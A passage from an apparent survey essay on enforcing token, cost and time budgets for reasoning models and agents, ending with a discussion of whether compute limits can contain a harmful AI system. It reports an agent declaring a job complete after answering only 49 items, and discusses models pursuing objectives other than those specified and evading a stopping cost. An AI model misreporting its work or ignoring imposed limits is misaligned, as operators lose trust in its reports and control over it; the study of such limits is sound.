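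However, when Hägele and colleagues set a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is better evidence about what a limit would do, because the model doesn't choose the budget. It suggests that long reasoning is mostly a sign that a run is going badly. A harness could check the output when the reasoning is unusually long, but lowering the cap for every run would probably not make errors more consistent.

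The same problem can make long reasoning look better than it is. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether a model's values bias its numerical estimates. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on their disfavoured side of a threshold, and that starting point could also explain the lower bias. The study therefore warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

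### Cutting off the reasoning

A cap can end a model's reasoning before it has written any answer. Software can avoid this by stopping the reasoning slightly earlier and making the model answer at once. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced an answer in this way after every reasoning step of five small models that answer questions about images. They added a sentence saying that the model had suddenly found the answer, followed by the opening of an answer field.

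Cutting off reasoning early lowered scores by widely varying amounts. On one set of mathematics questions, VL-Rethinker scored 70.5% with no reasoning and 73.0% with its usual amount. On another set, R1-VL scored 26.2% with no reasoning and 52.8% with its usual amount.

An ideal cut-off would have helped both models. If VL-Rethinker had stopped the first time it gave a right answer when forced to answer mid-reasoning, it would have scored 84.9% on its question set. On 11.9% of the questions, it reached the right answer but finished with a wrong one. Some of these early right answers may be lucky guesses, since a model that must answer after each of 20 steps gets many chances. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet the models went from right to wrong on 11% of those and 24% of open-ended questions.

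Stopping a model at its first right answer requires already knowing the answer. Caldarella and colleagues tried practical early-stopping methods, which removed up to half of the unnecessary reasoning but did not prevent the models from losing right answers. The best fixed cap also depends on the question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking sets in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

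For the decision whether to refuse a request, a cut-off may hardly matter. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters or so on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They cut each reasoning trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. To measure how much those responses disagreed, they used

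4q(1 − q)

where q is the share that refused. The value is 1 if half of the responses refuse and 0 if all agree. The average was already below 0.2 at the first cut, and a single trace has that value when about 95% of its responses go the same way.

Turning reasoning off left the usual decision unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. When reasoning did change decisions, three models complied more often with both harmless and harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, so no model improved on both kinds of error. A text classifier given the first reasoning token could predict almost nothing, but a simple classifier given the model's internal state at that token predicted the final decision with 76 to 88% accuracy. These models seem to decide mostly before they reason, so a larger reasoning budget would do little to improve their refusals.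 Larger commercial models may behave differently.

### Agents that run out of budget

An agent needs to reserve enough of its budget to deliver a result. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three jobs, each with millions of items: extracting details from product listings, rating how well products matched a search, and detecting text written by AI. Asking a model about every item would have cost far too much, so the agent had to build a cheaper tool, such as a small program or a small trained model, and apply it to the whole set.

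Each run had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and stored input tokens counting a tenth. The agents could check the remaining budget at any time and were told that the harness would end the run when the budget ran out. They had to save their answers in a particular file.

The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs for reaching the token limit, and eight of those had not produced the required file. Four of the eight were GPT 5.6 Sol runs. In one of them, the model needed to keep "an eye on the budget", according to a summary of its reasoning. It then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the token budget ran out soon afterwards. Being able to check how many tokens remained didn't help, because a single command could use them all. A separate limit on each command would have stopped the script while the agent still had enough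 tokens to write the file.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the cut-off disabled, although the instructions still stated the budget. Some results improved greatly:

| Model and job | Original average | Average with reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
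| GPT 5.6 Sol, rating matches | 0.198 | 0.272 |

In AI detection, guessing scores 0.5, and so does delivering nothing. Opus 5 did better than when it judged a sample of the documents one at a time. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell clearly short of their model's one-at-a-time score, compared with 48 before.

The reruns started from the beginning, so they don't show what the stopped runs would have produced with more tokens. The researchers also repeated only runs that had hit the limit. Some of these had probably gone unusually badly and would have gone better on a second try even with the same limit. Each average covers only two runs, so luck affects it more.

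A large token budget didn't prevent other mistakes either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened a file of millions of items, received the first 49 lines and a notice that there were more, and answered only 49. It reported the job complete with 4.95 million tokens left.

### Designs for running out of time

Engineers of real-time systems have several ways to make sure that a system has a usable answer when its time runs out. The simplest is an anytime algorithm, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988. The algorithm quickly finds a rough answer and keeps improving it, so the best answer so far is available whenever it is interrupted. A route planner, for example, can start with any route that reaches the destination and replace it whenever it finds a shorter one.

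A reasoning model doesn't work this way, because it usually has no answer until it finishes. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make such a method interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the budget each time. Suppose the harness gives a model 1,000 tokens for a complete answer, then 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and keeps the latest finished answer. If the cut-off comes after 14,000 tokens, only the first three attempts have finished, so the user gets the answer from the 4,000-token attempt. Once the first attempt has finished, the saved answer always comes from an attempt with more than a quarter of the tokens used so far.

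A route planner's later answer is never worse than its earlier one, because the program can compare the lengths of two routes and keep the shorter one. A harness can do the same for code by keeping the version that passes the most tests. If a question has no such check, the harness has no way to determine whether a 4,000-token answer is better than a 2,000-token one.

Imprecise computation, which Jane Liu and others developed from the late 1980s, divides each task into a mandatory part and an optional part. Suppose a camera task must run every 100 milliseconds. It needs 20 milliseconds to find obstacles roughly and up to 60 more to locate them exactly, and a steering task on the same processor needs 30. Together they could take 110 milliseconds, which is too long. But the mandatory work, including steering, takes only 50, so engineers can guarantee that work with a certified bound for it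 alone and let the exact calculation use whatever time remains.

For the agents that Sonthalia and colleagues tested, the mandatory part could have been to write a file that answers every item using a crude rule, and the optional part to build a better classifier. A run stopped any time after the mandatory part would still have delivered those answers. No one can certify how many tokens a model needs to write even a crude rule, so a mandatory part that must succeed should be ordinary code.

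The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses two controllers. A complex one normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one can always bring it to safety from certain states. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves those states. The driving coach's deadline handler acts when an answer is late, whereas a Simplex monitor also steps in when an answer is on time but dangerous.

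A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must take over as soon as a stationary obstacle is within 42 metres. This assumes that the car can't accelerate between checks and that the brakes respond at once. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee depends only on the monitor, the brakes and the simple controller.

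### A database migration stopped halfway

Software agents often have no safe way to stop partway through a task, as a car does by braking. Suppose an agent has to split the name column of a table of 10 million customers into separate columns for first and last names. If it converts the rows in place and runs out of tokens halfway, stopping is more dangerous than continuing, because the old software can't read the converted rows and the new software can't read the rest.

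The agent can instead change the database in steps that leave it usable throughout:

1. Add the two new columns and leave the old one alone.
2. Change the software so that it fills in both formats for new and edited customers, but still reads the old one.
3. Copy the existing names in batches of 10,000 rows.
4. Compare the two formats and correct any differences.
5. Switch the software to the new columns.
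6. Delete the old column.

Each batch in the third step should be a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. The same transaction records the number of the last row copied, which serves as a checkpoint. If the agent stops in the middle of a batch, the database undoes that batch, and a later run continues from the checkpoint. This protection uses no tokens and doesn't depend on what the model does.

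The first five steps are reversible as long as the software keeps the old column up to date. The sixth is not, so it should be a separate job that starts only after the new columns have worked for some time and someone has a tested backup.

The agent also needs a reserve for handing over. Before each unit of work, the harness should check that

R ≥ s + h

where R is the number of tokens left, s the most that the next unit can use and h the reserve. Suppose the budget is 1 million tokens and the preparation takes 150,000. The agent copies 20 batches at a time, which can use up to 30,000 tokens if it has to deal with malformed names, and the reserve is 100,000. That leaves 750,000 tokens for copying, enough for at least 25 units, or 5 million rows. If every unit uses its full allowance, the harness then stops the copying with half of the table done. The agent uses the reserve to report which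 rows it has copied, which names it couldn't split and what remains to be done. Customers notice nothing, because the software still reads the old column.

The calculation works only if the harness enforces the 30,000-token limit. If it checks the total only between requests, the reserve must also cover the largest possible overrun by a single request. The harness must also stop any scripts the agent has started, because they can keep changing the database after the model stops. Actions that reach other people, such as payments or emails, don't fit this pattern well because nobody can reliably undo them.

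An attacker could resume from checkpoints too, so an operator who also relies on the token cap to limit capability has to count tokens across all runs that share a checkpoint.

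## Can an agent be guaranteed to stop within its budget?

A reserve for handing over work helps only if the harness stops the agent before the reserve is used up. A harness can guarantee a maximum number of model calls, assuming the agent can't alter the harness. It can also guarantee a maximum number of tokens if the provider enforces a cap on each response. Guarantees about money and elapsed time are weaker, because they depend on providers, tools and networks outside the harness's control.

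### When the model decides whether to continue

An agent loop usually ends when the model produces an output without a tool call. This does not guarantee that the loop will stop, because nothing forces the model to stop calling tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) calls the resulting failure an infinite agentic loop, in which the program can keep calling models, tools or other agents because no effective limit applies to the cycle.

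Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code for models from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, works as follows:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads a label in the response that gives the reason the output ended.
3. If the model requested a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the label is missing or reads "tool_calls", the program goes back to the first step. Otherwise it returns the answer.

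The loop has no counter and no timeout. As long as the model keeps requesting searches, the program keeps calling it, with a longer conversation each round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the program has sent about 10 million tokens in total because it resends the whole history every time.

The break command in the code ends only the inner loop, which goes through the model's tool calls. If the model calls a tool other than web search, the program leaves the inner loop and sends the same conversation again. Because the conversation doesn't grow, it will never exceed the model's context window, which would cause an error and stop the program.

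Hou and colleagues built a scanner that looks for this kind of fault without running the code. It builds a graph of the program's calls, including those an agent framework makes implicitly, finds cycles that lead to resource-intensive operations, and checks whether a limit applies to each cycle. They ran it on 6,549 public repositories of Python agent software and found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

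The scan found a fault in 0.7% of the repositories. The true share is probably higher, because the scanner covers only eight frameworks and the researchers found seven more failures when they checked alerts from other tools. They also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. However, a confirmed failure here means that the code lacks a limit, which may never have led to a runaway agent.

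### A limit has to cover the path that repeats

Most popular frameworks already offer a limit. For example, LangChain can cap the number of iterations, and OpenAI's software for building agents can cap the number of turns. But developers can leave these limits out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place.

Suppose a writing agent may take at most ten turns, and a second model reviews its draft. If the reviewer rejects the draft, the program starts the writing agent again with another ten turns. Each run stays within its limit, but the program can start any number of runs. To guarantee that the program stops, there has to be a limit on the number of write-and-review cycles or on the total number of turns.

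Retries are the most common way to create such an outer cycle. Of the 68 failures, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents. A sample assistant published by Nvidia checks whether the model returned an empty answer. If so, it adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, repeating this until the answer is not empty. This works when the empty answer was a random glitch, but the assistant never stops if something in the conversation makes the model return nothing every time.

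The scanner also raised six false alarms, all for cycles that did have a limit, but in a place where the scanner failed to recognise it, such as a framework's default setting. A reviewer who looks only at the loop itself can make the same mistake.

### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents that spent more than their users intended, from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported losing about $2,150, the largest loss in the collection. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a fault in how it repeatedly summarised its context. The paper also lists 47 related entries, mostly requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing.

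The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects that had a budget option or had already received a complaint about costs, then searched their public issue trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The catalogue excludes closed products and projects with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without these keywords and found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified those reports. The same kinds of overrun evidently recur in independently written software, but nobody knows how often they occur per user or per run.

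Eleven of the catalogue's 110 entries involve several agents that share one budget. Khan reproduced the problem with three sub-agents that each make one model call at the same time. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checks the shared budget, calls the model, and records the cost when the answer arrives. All three check before any has recorded a cost, so they all proceed as if the full budget were available.

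The table gives the results in hundred-thousandths of a dollar. Each call cost 23 of these units and, to be safe, the careful versions set aside 31 before each call.

| Method | Budget | Calls made | Spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, check first and record later | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, one sub-agent at a time reserves the cost | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
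| Separate budget for each sub-agent | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budget for each sub-agent | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so the 30 trials are close to one trial repeated. They show how the fault works, but not how often it occurs in practice.

The third row shows the drawback of splitting a budget in advance. Each sub-agent received 20 units, less than the 31 it had to set aside, so none of them did any work. Sharing one budget, as in the second row, wastes less, but it depends on a programmer remembering to lock the budget during the check. Khan wrote the separate budgets in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can forbid copying a value. If a programmer gives the same budget to two sub-agents by mistake, the program doesn't compile.

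### Checking before or after the money is spent

A harness that checks the total only after each call can't prevent that call from exceeding the budget. Avilla's session, for example, had a ten-cent limit but stopped at twelve cents. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework by Ye and Tan for limiting agents' resources, has the same limitation, because token use is known only once a call is complete.

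To stay under a budget B, the harness has to reserve the highest possible cost of a call before making it. It allows the call only if

S + r ≤ B

where S is the money already spent or reserved and r is the most that the next call can cost. When the answer arrives, the harness replaces r with the actual cost.

Suppose the budget is $1, and each call reads 50,000 tokens at $3 per million and may write up to 25,000 at $15 per million. Each call can cost at most $0.15 + $0.375 = $0.525. If the model writes only 600 tokens per call, each call costs $0.159. The harness allows the first three calls, which cost $0.477 in total, but refuses the fourth because $0.477 + $0.525 is slightly more than $1. The agent stops with more than half of its budget left. If the harness had instead checked spending only after each call, the agent could have used the whole dollar, but its last call might have taken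 the total to more than $1.50.

Real-time engineers face the same trade-off with a loose time bound. In Khan's tests, a simple estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first brought the reservation down to nearly the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

Khan also compared reservation with five common safeguards on an agent that had a budget of two cents and kept retrying a failed task. Three of the safeguards limited the number of turns, and two tracked cost after each call. All five went over budget in 30 of 30 trials, while reservation never did. Limits on turns can allow large overspending because the cost of a turn varies. In another test, one such limit let the agent spend 14 times its budget.

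*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under strict permissions, separates checking that a call fits the budget from reserving its cost. A check refuses a call that is too large, but it doesn't set the money aside, so another sub-agent can spend the same money a moment later. A reservation removes the money from the available budget until the harness knows what the call cost. *Agent libOS* also charges each operation to the agent that performs it and to every agent above it in the chain, so a sub-agent can't exceed its parent's budget even if its own is larger.

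### Reasoning tokens and the provider's report

The reservation is only as accurate as the estimate r. Khan warns that the usual calculation fails for reasoning models if the output limit doesn't include hidden reasoning, which providers charge for. Khan estimates that hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. A call limited to 1,000 visible tokens might therefore incur charges for another 50,000 hidden tokens.

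Anthropic's and OpenAI's current caps on a single response include reasoning, so this problem arises only with caps that count just the visible text. But a developer has to set a cap that includes reasoning high enough for the longest useful reasoning, and the harness must reserve the full amount for each response. The bound is then sound, but most of the budget goes unused. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost for models with extended thinking.

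After the call, the harness depends on the provider to report the number of tokens. Khan cites four reports of missing or incorrect figures. For example, if a user cancels an answer halfway, the final message with the token count may never arrive. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the real cost. Two-thirds went over budget, and the average overrun across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by 138% on average. Checking the records against the actual bill every three calls reduced that overrun to 23%. A harness that always kept the whole reservation would not need the provider's report, but it would waste even more of the budget.

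A lost message can also cause an overrun. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give this example of two agents that may make one payment each:

1. Agent B makes its payment.
2. Agent A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller waits, assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget.
4. Agent B uses that allowance for another payment.
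5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have made three payments on a budget of two, although each step looked reasonable. In Zhu and Wang's solution, the controller keeps the allowance reserved until it has either a receipt for the payment or proof that it didn't happen. If it gets neither, it treats the allowance as spent. *Agent libOS* similarly charges the maximum when it can't determine whether an operation took place.

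The rule protects the budget but can keep an agent from finishing its work, because a few lost replies can use up its allowance even if none of its requests succeeded. Zhu and Wang also prove that agents that lose contact with one another can't all remain free to spend the same money, since none can tell whether another has already spent it. The money has to be divided in advance, which brings back the waste of separate budgets. Their proof assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules, so it does not cover an agent with another way to pay.

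### Proving that a plan ends

All of these methods limit spending, but an operator may also want to know before a run how many attempts the agent could make. This requires some structure in the agent's work. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use a plain agent loop, in which the model chooses each step as it goes. In Wei's proposed alternative, Graph Harness, the model or a template first produces a plan, which the harness then runs without changing it. The plan is a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps connected by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step.

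Each step v has a timeout τᵥ and may be retried bᵥ times. Once a step has succeeded, failed or been cancelled, it stays that way. The total running time is then at most

Σ τᵥ · (bᵥ + 1)

plus a fixed maximum for any step that waits for a person. The argument is short. The plan has a finite number of steps, and each can use only a finite number of attempts. Because no arrow leads backwards, the steps can't all be waiting for each other, so the run can't get stuck either.

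Wei has published a design but no working software. The bound also covers only one version of the plan. If the plan turns out to be wrong, the harness writes a new one with its own bound, so bounding the whole run also requires limiting the number of plans.

Not letting an agent redo finished steps is restrictive. Suppose an agent designs a database, writes a program for it and then tests the program. If the tests fail because the design was wrong, the agent has to go back to the design, which the harness has already marked as done. Wei deliberately excludes going back to a finished step.

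### What repair costs

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, allow a failed step to reopen an earlier one. They call this a repair. It reopens the chosen step and everything that depends on it, and gives all of those steps a fresh set of attempts. If mᵥ is the number of attempts that step v may use and R is the number of repairs allowed in the whole run, the total number of attempts A satisfies

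A ≤ (R + 1) · Σ mᵥ

A run has a first pass and at most R more, and no pass can use more attempts than its steps are allowed in total. The proof uses two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. Each attempt reduces the attempts left. A repair increases the attempts left but reduces the repairs left, which nothing can increase, so the run must end. A countdown in hours and minutes ends for the same reason, because the minutes return to 59 only when the hours go down by one.

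A plan with five steps, up to three attempts per step and R = 2 allows at most 5 × 3 = 15 attempts in one pass and 3 × 15 = 45 in the whole run. If the harness stops each attempt at 200,000 tokens, the run can use at most 9 million tokens. Without repairs, the limit would be 3 million.

A run could reach this limit if the first four steps each succeeded on the third attempt, the last step failed three times, and the agent then started again from the beginning and repeated this pattern twice. If the steps form a single chain and repairs only reopen the fourth step, each later pass involves just the last two steps, so the maximum is 15 + 6 + 6 = 27 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the larger figure because an operator can calculate it from the settings without tracing which steps depend on which.

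The limit of 200,000 tokens has to cover every token used during an attempt. If the agent can start a sub-agent with a separate budget, or if another language model checks the attempt afterward, the total can exceed 200,000.

### Why separate repair budgets can run forever

Each step already has its own attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step also had its own repair budget, two steps could keep repairing each other without using up either budget.

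An agent can loop forever without breaking any declared limit if a repair restores the repair budgets along with the attempts. In the database example, suppose the test step may request two repairs. When the test fails, it reopens the design. The test depends on the design, so the harness reopens the test as well and resets all its counters, including the one for repairs. The test step therefore has two repairs available again after every failure.

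A separate budget for each step would also make the run end, though later, if the harness never reset it. In the five-step plan, the four steps that have an earlier step to reopen could request two repairs each, or eight in total, which allows nine passes and 135 attempts. The essential requirement is therefore that nothing restores the budget. A single budget for the whole run makes this easy to check and allows far fewer attempts.

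Restarting the software after a crash can also reset the repair count to zero if the program keeps it only in memory. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore count repairs from a permanent log. When they removed this protection as an experiment, the test of their software ran without end instead of failing.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that every call to the agent and every check eventually ends, and that the run never pauses for a person's approval. If the first call hangs forever, the run never stops, but it stays within the limit of 45 attempts because a second attempt never begins. Bhardwaj and colleagues have not proved that their software as a whole correctly implements the procedure in the proof. They compared the two in a small experiment, using a limit of ten attempts and a scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. The number of attempts matched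 the prediction for all nine workloads, and with 12 or 16 faulty records the run stopped after ten attempts.

Their own software shows how a limit can fail even though the mathematics is correct. Each of its 69 ready-made agent tasks had a stated maximum running time. The software displayed this number and checked it before each attempt, but not during one. A task with a 120-second limit therefore ran for more than 300 seconds before an unrelated default setting stopped it.

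Fixing this fault revealed another. Sixty-five of the tasks allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, but when the researchers measured real agents, a typical attempt took 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed, because the old limit had never interrupted anything. For every declared limit, they advise asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it, and treating the limit as unenforced if none would.

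Even with the corrected time limit, a run can exceed its limit by the length of one check, because the software never interrupts a check and an unfinished check produces no verdict. In the released version, this can double the total time.

Ending within the limit also doesn't mean the agent has done anything useful. On one task, the agent used all its attempts in every run because it returned empty output, which the proof allows. Bhardwaj and colleagues separately prove that a run counts as done only if an independent check has accepted every step, whatever the agent reports. But the checks can be wrong. After repairing 47 faulty ones, the researchers tested the checks with a new kind of deliberate error, and the checks accepted 14 of 60 defective results.

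### Two ways to bound a stranger's program

Other engineers have already had to run programs they didn't write and don't trust. Ethereum, a blockchain, and Linux, an operating system, solve this problem in opposite ways.

Thousands of computers in the Ethereum network run programs that anyone can submit. These programs may contain loops of any kind, and nobody checks in advance whether they end. Instead, every instruction has a price in a unit called gas. An addition costs 3 gas, for example, and storing a new value permanently costs 20,000 or more. Whoever starts a program sets a gas limit and must have enough money to pay for all of it. The network subtracts the price of each instruction from the remaining gas before running it. If too little remains, the program stops, the network undoes all the changes it made, and the user still pays for the gas used.

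If one program calls another, the second uses gas from the first one's allowance. Sub-programs therefore can't increase the total, however many there are. An agent's budget needs the same property when the agent starts sub-agents.

A gas budget limits how much work a program does, not how long it runs, so the gas charged for each instruction has to reflect the time it takes. In 2016, attackers slowed the whole Ethereum network by using instructions whose gas charge was far too low for the disk access they caused. Ethereum's developers responded by raising the charge for one of these instructions from 20 gas to 700.

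Linux takes the other approach with eBPF, a system that lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that runs forever there could freeze the machine. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier goes through its possible paths, tracking the range of values each variable can have. It rejects the program if it can't establish that every path ends and uses memory safely. Until 2019 the verifier accepted no loops. It now accepts a loop if it can follow it to the end, but it rejects the program if it has to examine more than a million instructions. Some harmless programs therefore fail the check, and developers have to simplify them.

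Even an accepted program can be slow. The kernel offers a function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times, and programs can nest such repetitions. A program that is guaranteed to stop may therefore still stop too late, as with the cap on comparisons in Takano's scan matcher.

A verifier like the one in Linux can examine an agent's harness, though not the choices the language model will make. The scanner by Hou and colleagues is similar, but it only looks for missing limits and doesn't prove that the rest of the code is sound. A harness could also require the model to write a plan, then reject the plan if its maximum usage is above the budget. Graph Harness and *Bounded Loops* make this possible.

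The gas method suits the model's own calls better, because metering doesn't require understanding what is being measured. But it is harder to apply to them than to Ethereum programs, for two reasons. First, Khan points out that the price of an instruction is fixed in advance, whereas the cost of a model call is known only afterwards, from the provider's count. The harness therefore has to reserve a maximum for the whole call. Second, Ethereum can undo everything a program did before it ran out of gas, whereas an email the agent has sent can't be recalled.

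### Which assumptions carry over from real-time software

An engineer who calculates a worst-case execution time relies on a number of assumptions about the program and the machine. Some of them hold for agents, or a careful developer can make them hold:

- Every loop has a maximum number of repetitions. A counter in the harness can ensure this if it covers the whole path that repeats and nothing resets it.
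- Recursion has a known depth. The equivalent for agents is a limit on how many levels of sub-agents an agent can create, with all of them charged to the same budget.
- Each step does a limited amount of work. This holds for tokens if the harness limits the input and the provider enforces a cap that includes reasoning.
- The engineer can inspect the program that enforces the bound. The harness is ordinary code, and developers can keep the part that counts and stops small enough to check thoroughly.

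Other assumptions fail:

- Each step has a known longest time. A model on a shared server has no certified maximum time per token, and a tool may wait for a website that never responds. A timeout lets the harness stop waiting and return a fallback, but the website may still carry out the request.
- The code is complete before it runs. Agents write and start new programs while they work, so nobody can analyse all the code in advance.
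- The hardware and software stay the same. A provider can change the model, the way it splits text into tokens, the servers or the prices, and each change can invalidate earlier measurements.
- The engineer can measure the resource directly. A developer can time a processor on a test bench, but has to take the provider's word for the number of hidden reasoning tokens and may learn the true cost only from the bill.
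- The program never waits for a person. An agent that needs approval can wait for days unless the harness treats silence as a refusal after a fixed time.

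## Can a compute limit contain a system that would do harm?

A harness can enforce a limit on the number of model calls an agent makes. An operator who suspects that the agent might do harm also wants to know what the agent can do before it stops. Theorists disagree about whether anyone could check this in advance, and a limit on running time changes the answer.

### The argument that containment is incomputable

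Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any person. To contain it, an operator would need a procedure that examines a program and its input, blocks the program if it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. They prove that no procedure can do this correctly for every program:

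1. Suppose that a checker always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T with any input, and cut it off from the outside world so that it can't harm anyone just by running.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm exactly when T halts.
5. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no general procedure can do, so the checker can't exist.

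To apply this to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the system can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. They doubt that this approach would help with a superintelligence, because people would want to use the superintelligence on problems like epidemics and poverty, which need unrestricted programs and a lot of information about the world. In practice, they expect at best a checker with an error rate that is small but never zero.

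### What a limit on running time changes

The proof works only if T might run forever. If the harness stops every program after B steps, a checker can run the new program in isolation for B steps and see whether it reaches the harmful action.

The same example shows that halting is not evidence that a program is harmless, since the new program does harm only if T halts. A step limit prevents the harm only if it stops T before T finishes.

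Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always halt. A single pass through an ordinary network always halts, but agent loops are not guaranteed to, and neither are some forms of test-time scaling, in which software makes the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop. Melo and colleagues would guarantee halting with a counter for the whole run, or with an internal parameter that forces the model into a final state after a set number of iterations.

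They also assume a judge function, a program that receives an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If every input is L bits long, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. Whether the system is safe, as defined by the judge, is then decidable.

Even with a compute limit, it may be impossible in practice to determine whether a system would do harm. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 10²⁴, as an example of a tractable bound. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second could finish that many in two weeks. Suppose each step is one arithmetic operation and the system is a model with 100 billion active parameters, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations. In two weeks, the supercomputer could check 12 billion answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is just enough to try every two-token prompt, while there are 10⁵⁰⁰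 prompts of 100 tokens.

Even this calculation is too optimistic. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the checker would have to consider many possible answers to each prompt. If the model uses tools, every possible reply from a website or database is also an input.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues that the behaviour of any sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducible, which would mean nobody can predict it by a shortcut. With a step limit, an assessor can at least run the system to the end, but only on the inputs they have time to try.

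Melo and colleagues describe a method that avoids the search and takes less compute. The software applies the judge to each output as the model produces it, and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. This needs one check per output, however many inputs are possible.

The guarantee is then only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. A command to delete a folder may be routine tidying or may destroy the only copy of a hospital's records. A judge given only the input and the command can't distinguish these cases if neither mentions whether a backup exists. Melo and colleagues state that a guarantee of halting does not guarantee alignment; it only makes alignment something a computer could in principle check.

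They also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, by having it maximise

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. A system that really maximised U would stop eventually. But Melo and colleagues themselves discuss the possibility that a trained model pursues a different objective from the one its developers specified, and such a model might ignore the cost. A counter outside the model works either way.

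### The reply from worst cases

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system. But in the worst case the search is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most theorists expect the time needed for such problems to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴, so perfect play is computable in principle, but no computer could work through them all.

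Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite hardware configurations, or determine in general whether a system will keep the property after it next modifies itself. I think these two results matter less for a system with a compute bound, because the first allows hardware of any size and the second allows the modified programs to run forever on endlessly many inputs. If an operator fixes a maximum hardware size and applies the same step limit to every version, the problem becomes finite again, although the operator has to solve it for each version. The obstacle is then the amount of computation required, as it was for a single system. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that whether a particular system ever does harm is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

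The paper also discusses limiting how many steps ahead an agent may plan. This makes the agent's possible plans finite, but it also prevents the agent from foreseeing harm beyond that limit. For example, an agent that looks ten steps ahead can't avoid a disaster its plan would cause at step eleven.

### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

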